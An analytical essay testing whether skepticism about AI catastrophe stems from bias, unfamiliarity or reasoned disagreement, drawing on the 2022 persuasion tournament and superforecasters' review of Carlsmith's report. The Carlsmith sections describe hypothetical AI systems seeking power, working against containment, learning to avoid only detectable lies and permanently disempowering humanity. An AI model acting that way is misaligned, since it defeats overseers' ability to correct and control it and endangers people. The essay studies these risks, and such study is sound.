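# Empirical tests of whether skepticism about AI catastrophe reflects bias or unfamiliarity

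## What the charge against skeptics says and how it could be tested

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other similarly prominent scientists think the danger is remote or imaginary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and puts it below 1%.

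A risk estimate is the probability that a person gives to an AI catastrophe by a stated date. Skeptics give a very low estimate or think that other people overstate the danger. Concerned people give a substantial one, and they often explain the gap by saying that skeptics have not read the arguments, or cannot take them in because of where they work or what they would like to be true. These are claims about why people believe things, so researchers can check them without first settling whether AI is dangerous. Since 2022, researchers have gathered relevant evidence from forecasting tournaments, an organised exchange between the two camps, surveys of AI experts, and experiments that present the arguments to people and measure what changes.

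### Who makes the charge

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts skeptics by the cause of their doubt. Some are public intellectuals with no training in the subject. Some are AI researchers, whom Yampolskiy calls the wrong experts because knowing how to build a system differs from knowing how it might do harm, just as a cement specialist need not know where a building's emergency exits should go. Others have not read the main books, or have met only weak versions of the argument and dismissed those. He also argues that people whose salary, stock options and reputation depend on AI have an obvious reason to find it safe, and compares them with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. He adds ordinary optimism, confirmation bias and a threat to self-worth, because people may resist the news that a machine will soon outdo them.

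Yampolskiy's remedy is education. He thinks an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and stay unconvinced. If he is right, well-read skeptics should be rare. But he does not count how many skeptics belong to each of his types, so he lists possible causes of doubt without estimating how much each one produces. He also appeals to authority inconsistently. In the thread *Yampolskiy on AI Risk Skepticism* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, a commenter complained that he cites scientific consensus against the deniers but calls AI researchers mistaken when their consensus goes the other way.

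In a later survey, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify the same objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, and so assume that each is a mistake. They attribute the lack of urgency to a lack of education, but write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive.

Field makes a narrower claim, based on data from 111 AI experts. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety vocabulary, and Field concludes that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research" than from disagreement with its premises. Field partly blames the cartoonish, Terminator-style picture of the danger that reaches most people, including AI experts.

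Some people who worry about AI catastrophe attribute skepticism to habits of mind. They say machine-learning researchers think it cautious to predict modest effects, when caution about a dangerous technology would mean preparing for large ones. They also say these researchers wait for an unmistakable alarm that may never come, assume that future systems will resemble the ones they already build, and think about extinction in the detached way people think about myths. This is a charge of bias rather than of ignorance or greed, but some of this behavior can be described more favorably. A researcher who gives little weight to long abstract arguments and wants direct experimental evidence is applying a standard of evidence. That standard may be wrong for this problem, but calling it a bias from the outset assumes the answer.

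### The mirror charge

Skeptics make the same kind of charge against people concerned about AI risk. Yampolskiy collected some of the ruder versions, in which the concerned are "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "fearmongers". A more serious version is that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high, and that people who already thought the risk high were more likely to choose those jobs. A poll of safety researchers would therefore find alarm whether or not the evidence warranted it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from the people the conclusion is about. Many of the concerned also share forums, fellowships and friends, and a person who believes she is helping to save humanity has a reason, apart from the evidence, to keep believing it needs saving.

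People concerned about AI catastrophe reply that safety research is a poor route to wealth, and that people at AI companies gain at least as much by playing the danger down. Both replies are fair, but they also show how easy it is to explain a view by financial motives. Anyone can use this explanation against either camp by changing a few words, and could apply it to views on nuclear war or climate change too.

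People concerned about AI catastrophe can be unfamiliar with the other side's arguments too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that criticism of the existential-risk case has appeared particularly in popular media, so a concerned person who reads mostly technical papers may never have seen a careful version of it. The word "denialism" also implies part of the charge against skeptics without evidence. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a post in the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Emily (2026) objects that it casts opponents as afraid, under-informed or given to wishful thinking. She is writing about resistance to AI in general and criticizing AI's boosters, but a skeptic about catastrophe could make the same objection.

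### What the cause of a belief can and cannot show

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, opens with a simple example. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers the name, Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and also supports it. By contrast, "You only think that because you work for an AI company" names a cause and implies that the belief has no support.

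A debunking argument turns this remark into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that some cause led a person to hold a belief, and the second is that this cause has no connection with whether the belief is true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Concluding that the belief is false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. For example, an engineer may think AI is safe because her salary depends on believing it, and AI may still be safe.

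Still, learning what caused a belief can undermine it without showing that it is false. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone believe, correctly, that Augusta is the capital of Maine. Once she learns about the hypnotist, she should stop relying on the belief until she has checked a map, because she would have been just as sure of Portland if the hypnotist had chosen Portland. Philosophers call what she has learned an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes her reason for the belief without giving her a reason to believe the opposite.

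Everyone's beliefs are shaped partly by irrelevant influences, which Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines as influences that affect a belief but have no bearing on its truth. Upbringing is the source of many of them. If they all undermined the beliefs they affected, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything controversial. To identify the harmful ones, Vavova imagines an experiment in which subjects watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients. They later learn that half of them saw subliminal cues in the video that pushed them toward one reading of the data. A subject who became convinced that pet therapy works cannot argue that, because it works, she must have been in the other half, since that assumes the very belief she needs to justify. Her chance of having misread the data is about 50%, so she should become less confident. The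 experimenter could conceivably have been primed too, but she has no evidence of it and can keep her confidence.

Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken about it, where that reason is independent of the belief and the arguments for it. Someone who accuses a skeptic of bias for working at an AI company therefore needs evidence that such jobs distort judgement about risk, and that evidence cannot assume the risk is high. A skeptic who dismisses concerned people as a cult likewise needs evidence of distorted judgement that does not assume the risk is low.

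White doubts that learning what caused people's opinions gives anyone a reason for doubt beyond the disagreement itself. On his view, a person has no more reason to lose confidence when opinions line up with people's backgrounds than when the same opinions are scattered at random. Worsnip disagrees in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*. When a billionaire concludes that income tax is theft, the fit between the belief and his interests is some evidence that the interests produced it. This is because motivated reasoning, in which the wish to believe something shapes how a person handles the evidence, is very common, while unbiased reasoning would reach such a convenient conclusion only by coincidence. So if opinions line up with interests across a whole dispute, both sides have grounds for suspicion.

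Worsnip seems to have the stronger argument, and his conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to win the AI debate by debunking the other side. If engineers at AI companies tend to be calm about the risk and employees of safety organisations tend to be alarmed, a skeptic who fits that pattern should be less confident in her estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe. But she has no reason yet to adopt an estimate of 50% from someone whose position is just as suspect.

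### Three explanations of a low estimate

A person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% may be unfamiliar with the arguments or may not understand them, even if she reasons sensibly from the evidence she has. The bias explanation is that she knows the arguments but rejects them for reasons unrelated to their merit. A third explanation is reasoned disagreement, in which she understands the arguments but rejects a premise or weighs the evidence differently. For example, she might think that superhuman systems are a century away, or that AI will fail in small ways first and engineers will learn from the failures.

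Each explanation leads to different expectations about what researchers would find.

| | Unfamiliarity | Bias | Reasoned disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the arguments | Skeptics know less than the concerned | Skeptics may know just as much | Skeptics know as much and can name the premise they reject |
| Estimates after exposure to the arguments | Rise, and stay higher | Hardly move | Hardly move, unless the material contains a point new to them |
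| Estimates after new evidence | Move little until someone explains why the evidence matters | Move on reassuring news, stay put on alarming news | Move either way, about as far as the skeptic said beforehand |
| Link with interests | None, apart from jobs that teach people the arguments | Low estimates cluster among people who gain from AI | Weak; people with different interests reject the same premise |

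Worsnip explains why a biased person can still argue well, as in the first row of the bias column. People can rarely believe something just by wanting to. Instead, they look for favorable evidence, give it extra weight and explain away the rest. Because they don't notice themselves doing this, they feel they are following the argument where it leads, and can defend their conclusion with sophistication and complete sincerity. An interviewer who asks skeptics for their reasons may therefore hear good ones from both the biased and the unbiased.

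The natural way to test whether skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments is to present them to skeptics and see whether their estimates of the risk rise. If a ten-minute reading changes nothing, though, a defender of this explanation can say that skeptics need to read a book, and later that they need a month of discussion. Unless defenders specify how much exposure would be enough, no study could refute the explanation. And if well-informed skeptics still don't raise their estimates, that result fits bias about as well as it fits reasoned disagreement.

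New evidence can do more to separate those two if the skeptic commits in advance to a crux, a question whose answer would change her risk estimate. If the answer goes against her and her estimate does not move, bias becomes a more likely explanation, though she may have had good reason to reconsider how much the question mattered.

Correlations with interests need similar care, partly because the interests need not be financial. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research on "cultural cognition", the tendency of people to fit their view of contested science, such as global warming, to politics they already hold. Professional identity might shape views of AI risk in the same way, for safety researchers as much as for engineers. It is also hard to tell which way the cause runs. If employees of AI companies give low estimates of the risk, the job may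 have lowered their estimates, or people with high estimates may have refused the job.

### Superforecasters and the year 2100

Several of the studies rely on superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The term comes from work in the 2010s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting competition sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers estimated the probability of world events, and most of the questions were resolved within about a year. The researchers called roughly the top 2% superforecasters, and this group continued to do well in later rounds.

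Researchers commonly grade such forecasts with the Brier score. In its simplest form it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster can be unlucky, but over hundreds of questions most of the luck averages out.

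Superforecasters are useful for testing the charge because few of them have a career in AI to protect, which makes financial interest a poor explanation for a low estimate. They also have more practice with small probabilities than most people. But they may lack knowledge of AI, so studies usually compare them with domain experts, people recruited for their knowledge of AI or of another risk under study.

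Their record cannot settle who is right about 2100, the date many of the questions use. Nobody can score a forecast before its date arrives, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to score it. Even reaching 2100 safely would tell us little. If a skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a concerned forecaster put it at 20%, both thought a safe century was likelier, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, so that outcome would favour the skeptic by odds of only about 1.24 to 1.

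Researchers can score forecasts about nearer events, such as how fast AI improves over two or three years. A good score on these is evidence about the accuracy of someone's forecasts for 2100 only if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasting most of a century ahead, and the tournaments that identified superforecasters were too short to test that.

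## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put superforecasters and domain experts on the same teams and offered them money to change each other's minds about the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held it from June to October 2022. The tournament helps test whether skepticism reflects bias or unfamiliarity because dozens of people with low estimates of AI risk spent months alongside people with much higher ones, who had an incentive to explain their reasoning.

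Tetlock and Karger began planning the tournament in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice* (2020), and many people were citing its estimates of the risk from each major threat, although they were one man's opinion. Other estimates were hard to compare because their definitions of disaster ranged from a nuisance to human extinction. The organizers spent about six months writing definitions so that any disagreement among participants would be about the same event.

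The institute has published two conflicting breakdowns of the tournament's 169 participants. Its web series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The full report, *Forecasting existential risks* by Karger et al. (2023), counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The report seems to be right, because its experts by field add up to 80 (32 on AI, 15 on long-run risk in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate). Also, 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI catastrophe, which is more than the 80 in the web series.

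The organizers looked for experts at universities, companies and organizations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then screened the applicants by their publications and work history.

### Four stages and three kinds of payment

Karger described the stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants began alone, giving a probability and a written rationale for each question. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields grouped together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make a last change.

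The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe. Every participant had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by a given year.

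A tournament can easily pay forecasters for accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but it cannot do so for one that resolves in 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what other participants would forecast, and earned more for coming closer. The reasoning is that if the others are careful and want the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the right answer oneself. But if the others all share a mistake, participants earn more by predicting that mistake.

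Participants could also win prizes for good rationales. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". Unlike a survey, the tournament therefore gave concerned experts an incentive to find arguments that would persuade skeptics.

### The forecasts

The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers an existential catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, so someone who mainly fears that outcome could honestly give low estimates.

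These are the median forecasts for AI, with the number of people who answered:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2050, the ratio was about 37 to 1, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

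Experts and superforecasters differed by nearly the same ratio on nuclear war as on AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments would produce a gap on AI, since specialists should know them, but it is an odd explanation when a similar gap appears on nuclear war, whose dangers hardly anyone needs explained. Superforecasters didn't give lower estimates for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to work from, at about 0.004%.

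Karger also found that people who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about the others. He suggests that the AI dispute may reflect a more general disagreement about how fragile the world is. If so, a better explanation of how AI works would probably do little to resolve the dispute.

The two camps disagreed less about AI progress than about AI risk. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They differed far more about consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

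After the tournament, the organizers also asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas, arrives by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, still a third of what the AI experts had estimated without that assumption. So most superforecasters did not get their low estimates by assuming that AI progress would stall.

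In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who rejected the subject out of prejudice would be unlikely to divide the resources that way.

### Months of discussion and little movement

Karger et al. report "minimal convergence" of beliefs over the tournament, with the widest disagreement about AI. The medians in the table are from after the teams had merged and argued. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. This finding concerns the long-range risk questions. Karger has said that too few people forecast the 45 shorter-range questions both early and late for a comparison, which he calls a flaw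 in the project.

The experts did not change their minds either. A reader concerned about AI risk might say that the experts had already heard the superforecasters' objections, while the superforecasters were hearing serious arguments for the first time. But that makes it harder to explain why the superforecasters did not change their minds, since people should be more likely to do so when good arguments are new to them.

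Research assistants read the rationales, millions of words in all, and summarised the main arguments. The more concerned participants expected fast progress to continue. They doubted developers would manage to align AI systems with human values, and they thought people would keep deploying more powerful systems anyway. The less concerned expected the scaling laws to break down, so that training larger models on more data would no longer bring regular gains in performance. They were more hopeful about alignment, and they thought regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use. Some also doubted extinction in particular, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down.

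These are objections to specific premises, as one would expect if the skeptics had reasoned their way to disagreement. They don't rule out bias, since motivated reasoners can also produce good objections. Karger adds that the summary reflects the staff's understanding of what people wrote, and quantifying text on that scale is hard.

### Predicting what other people think

Reciprocal scoring measured how well each participant could predict the others' views. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the people best at this gave lower risk estimates. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Experts in the top fifth also gave lower estimates than other experts, by about a factor of ten on many questions.

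Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk also made an error about the other side, overestimating how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This seems to count against the idea that skeptics are the ones who haven't understood the other side.

However, the measure can reward forecasters for simply holding a common opinion. Most participants gave low estimates, and people commonly assume that others think much as they do. Suppose two forecasters each guess that everyone else shares their opinion, and one puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.5% while the other puts it at 25%. Against a superforecaster median of 0.38%, the first gets an excellent score and the second a terrible one, though neither has learned anything about anyone's reasoning. A forecaster can also predict a number correctly without understanding the argument behind it. The institute has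 some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast more accurately, but only for short-range events.

The 2025 article suggests that participants may not have weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, since four months of discussion did not bring their views together. People may instead look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will check the answer within their lifetime. As support, the article notes that strong AI-risk proponents made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

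That evidence is weaker than it seems. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous around 2045 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The general mechanism could apply to skeptics as easily as to the concerned, since a superforecaster whose reputation rests on short-range questions risks no more embarrassment over a forecast for 2100 than anyone else does. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later scoring of the near-term questions, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

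### Who had met the arguments before

The experts came to the tournament with much more exposure to the subject than the superforecasters. In a survey of participants, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long treated AI risk as a priority. These are rough proxies for exposure, since someone can, for example, read widely on the subject without ever attending a meetup.

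These figures fit the unfamiliarity diagnosis, in which one group knew the arguments and the other mostly didn't. They fit a selection effect just as well, since a community that knows the arguments also attracts people who already find them convincing. Karger et al. also warn that the experts who signed up are not representative of their fields.

Dropout may have strengthened this selection effect. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters were used to long tournaments as a hobby, but an AI researcher with no interest in existential risk had little reason to join and even less to stay for four months. The experts who remained may therefore have been unusually open to the idea that AI could end civilisation. Only about 30 AI experts answered each AI question, so a few different recruits could also have shifted the expert median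 noticeably.

### Did they actually argue?

If the two sides hardly talked, their failure to converge is weak evidence of what would happen if they talked more. Several participants have said the discussion was poor. One, who was skeptical of existential risk in general, recalled that nobody on his first team, himself included, started a conversation, and he soon withdrew. He was bored by rewording the same doubt for some sixty questions, and said the whole thing felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey designed to shift respondents' opinions.

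Another participant thought that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, which he found hardly better than ordinary internet conversation. One member held that such a catastrophe could happen only if God decided to end the world. The same participant says that the organizers seem to have counted him as a superforecaster though he isn't one. Someone else saw forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and hoped the organizers had filtered them out.

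Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although it continued for nearly three months. He also thought 59 questions were too many to discuss well, and would have preferred to focus on cruxes such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable.

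That one case fits the unfamiliarity diagnosis, because the man lacked specific knowledge, was pointed to the relevant work, and changed his mind. McCluskey suspected the man had other doubts that never came up.

McCluskey also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. The tournament started with 32 AI experts, and about half of all experts had left by the end, so some superforecasters probably had few AI specialists to argue with. A biology expert wrote that on AI he went along with what others were predicting.

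One participant complained in turn that most of the concerned people he dealt with had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with substantial criticism of their position. Others blamed the format, because asynchronous comment threads were poorly suited to such complicated subjects and the rules did not require anyone to post after the first team stage.

The organizers give a more favourable picture. Karger et al. describe months of debate and the exchange of millions of words. Karger estimates that participants wrote around a million words about AI, or about 6,000 each if everyone had contributed equally. That is substantial, but it is closer to a long article each than to the kind of study that Yampolskiy thinks would convince a skeptic. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger rejected the complaint of poor engagement mainly by citing a smaller 2023 follow-up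 whose participants spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone.

The institute's best reply about the tournament itself is that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If a lack of discussion had been the main obstacle, those who wrote and read the most should have moved toward each other. This test is imperfect because people who argue at length may be the ones most sure of themselves. The testimony also comes from a handful of people who cared enough to comment afterwards, each of whom saw one or two teams. Engagement seems to have been thin in places and uneven overall. The tournament is therefore good evidence that moderate exposure, in writing and among many other topics, does not persuade skeptics, but weak evidence about what sustained argument would do.

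### Anchoring on earlier estimates

Another criticism is that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have held the experts' estimates near 5%. The briefing material for the AI questions listed seven earlier published estimates and surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 1 in 10, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The critic suggested that the superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring and may have noticed that most of the estimates came from effective altruists.

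Both groups saw the list, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below all but one of the point estimates on it. Anchoring therefore explains the gap only if it affected experts much more strongly, and nobody showed that it did. The experts' medians, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, also differ from 5%. The list may even have lowered estimates. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the extreme opinion and did not want to look crazier than that.

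In a separate experiment, the institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on the answer format and the examples shown. One group answered in percentages, and its median was 5%. The other group answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of rare events expressed the same way. Its median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess, because the comparison had tested only members of the public. If the format shifted the tournament participants' estimates by even a hundredth of that factor, the shift would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

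## Superforecasters who reviewed a full report on power-seeking AI

Participants in the persuasion tournament had dozens of questions to answer, and one superforecaster later wrote that their subgroup barely argued. In another project from the same period, superforecasters studied a single argument at length. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the case for concern in about fifty pages and gives a probability for each step. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, had 21 of them read and review the report and give their own probabilities. Ten of the 21 described themselves as AI experts.

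The reviewers first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then moved the questions to a shared platform, where twelve more superforecasters joined and participants could challenge one another. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for final changes and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the review. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had proposed the review before the exchange collapsed. Both funders took AI risk seriously, so reviewers who wanted to please the client had a reason to give high estimates.

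Yampolskiy claims that well-read skeptics should be rare. The review tests this claim better than the tournament does, because the reviewers' job was to assess a careful statement of the argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An agent can pursue almost any long-term goal better with more money, more computing power and less risk of being switched off. Carlsmith therefore thinks that capable AI systems with faulty goals would, by default, have reasons to seek power over people. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

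His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could gain by having power over people. The six premises, all about events by 2070, are:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
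2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
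6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six. Carlsmith's figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. By the time the superforecasters answered, they therefore disagreed with him by more than a comparison with 5% suggests.

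### Where the two sides part

The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. The last two columns show the chance that a premise and all the earlier ones are true, calculated by multiplying the figures down the list.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, multiplied so far | Superforecasters, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
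| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. These are that powerful AI agents will be possible by 2070, that people will want to build them, and that making them safe will be much harder than making them look safe. The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his figure. But they found the fourth premise, high-impact failures, less likely than he did, which brings the estimates close together. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and the superforecasters' numbers imply 10%.

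Most of the disagreement comes from the last two premises. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% and 95% for these, the product of their estimates for all the premises would have been 4%. The fifth premise alone accounts for an eightfold difference.

The typical reviewer accepted that powerful AI is a realistic prospect and that alignment might be hard, but doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control. This fits poorly with the idea that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who hold that idea often picture a skeptic who thinks powerful AI is science fiction or has never heard why alignment might be hard.

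Carlsmith himself gives reasons for that doubt. He expects people to notice and correct some attempts by AI systems to gain power, and thinks a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. High-profile nuclear accidents helped shrink the use of nuclear power in some countries, and nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Power-seeking systems would also need money and computing power, and would have to get past defences that may use AI.

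He also explains why early failures may not be enough of a warning. People can recognise a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, for example, and governments have still not solved climate change. Training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems will be better at judging which misbehaviour people will catch, so the warnings could become rarer while the danger remains. Some developers may also go ahead despite the warnings.

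Anyone who has read the report has seen both lists, so a reader can arrive at 5% or 40% for the fifth premise by weighing the same considerations differently, without having missed an argument. Carlsmith has made this point too, and allows that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging those weights.

### A premise about values

Unlike the other premises, the sixth concerns how bad permanent disempowerment would be, which a forecaster cannot answer by predicting events. Carlsmith, following Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. Someone who expected the AI systems in charge to create a good future could deny that disempowerment qualifies. One reason to expect that, which Carlsmith considers a bad one, is a belief that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share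 the same goals because those goals are objectively right.

A person might also doubt the premise because "disempowerment" can mean several things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of it and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. A superforecaster could reasonably answer 40% by assuming a mild notion, or by assuming a severe one and hoping for benevolent machines. Carlsmith was less willing to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics.

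If the superforecasters had given this premise 95% instead of 40% and kept their other estimates, the product would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%. That is still a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, so the difference on this premise explains only part of the gap.

### Multiplying the numbers in the spreadsheet

The superforecasters' stated median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for each premise. Some of this difference arises because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three people each estimate two probabilities. One says 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 50% and 50%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%. But the median estimate for each probability is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%.

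The group's earlier answers show that multiplying the median probabilities for the premises is an unreliable way to estimate its overall forecast. When the 21 reviewers worked alone, the premise medians multiplied to 0.9%, while the median of the overall probabilities they stated was 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the stated median had risen to 1%. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, it would be unwise to infer from the medians alone whether the group had become more or less worried.

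A public spreadsheet lists the answers that each of the 21 gave alone, identified by number, so anyone can check whether an individual's total matches the product of that person's premises. Eighteen gave a total as a single number. For thirteen of them it matches the product, allowing for rounding. The others include these:

| Reviewer | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
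| AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

AI Expert 10's mismatch may have arisen because Carlsmith averaged two sets of forecasts that the expert gave under different definitions of strategic awareness. AI Expert 4's mismatch is harder to explain. The expert's forecasts for the premises imply a risk about 700 times lower than the stated total.

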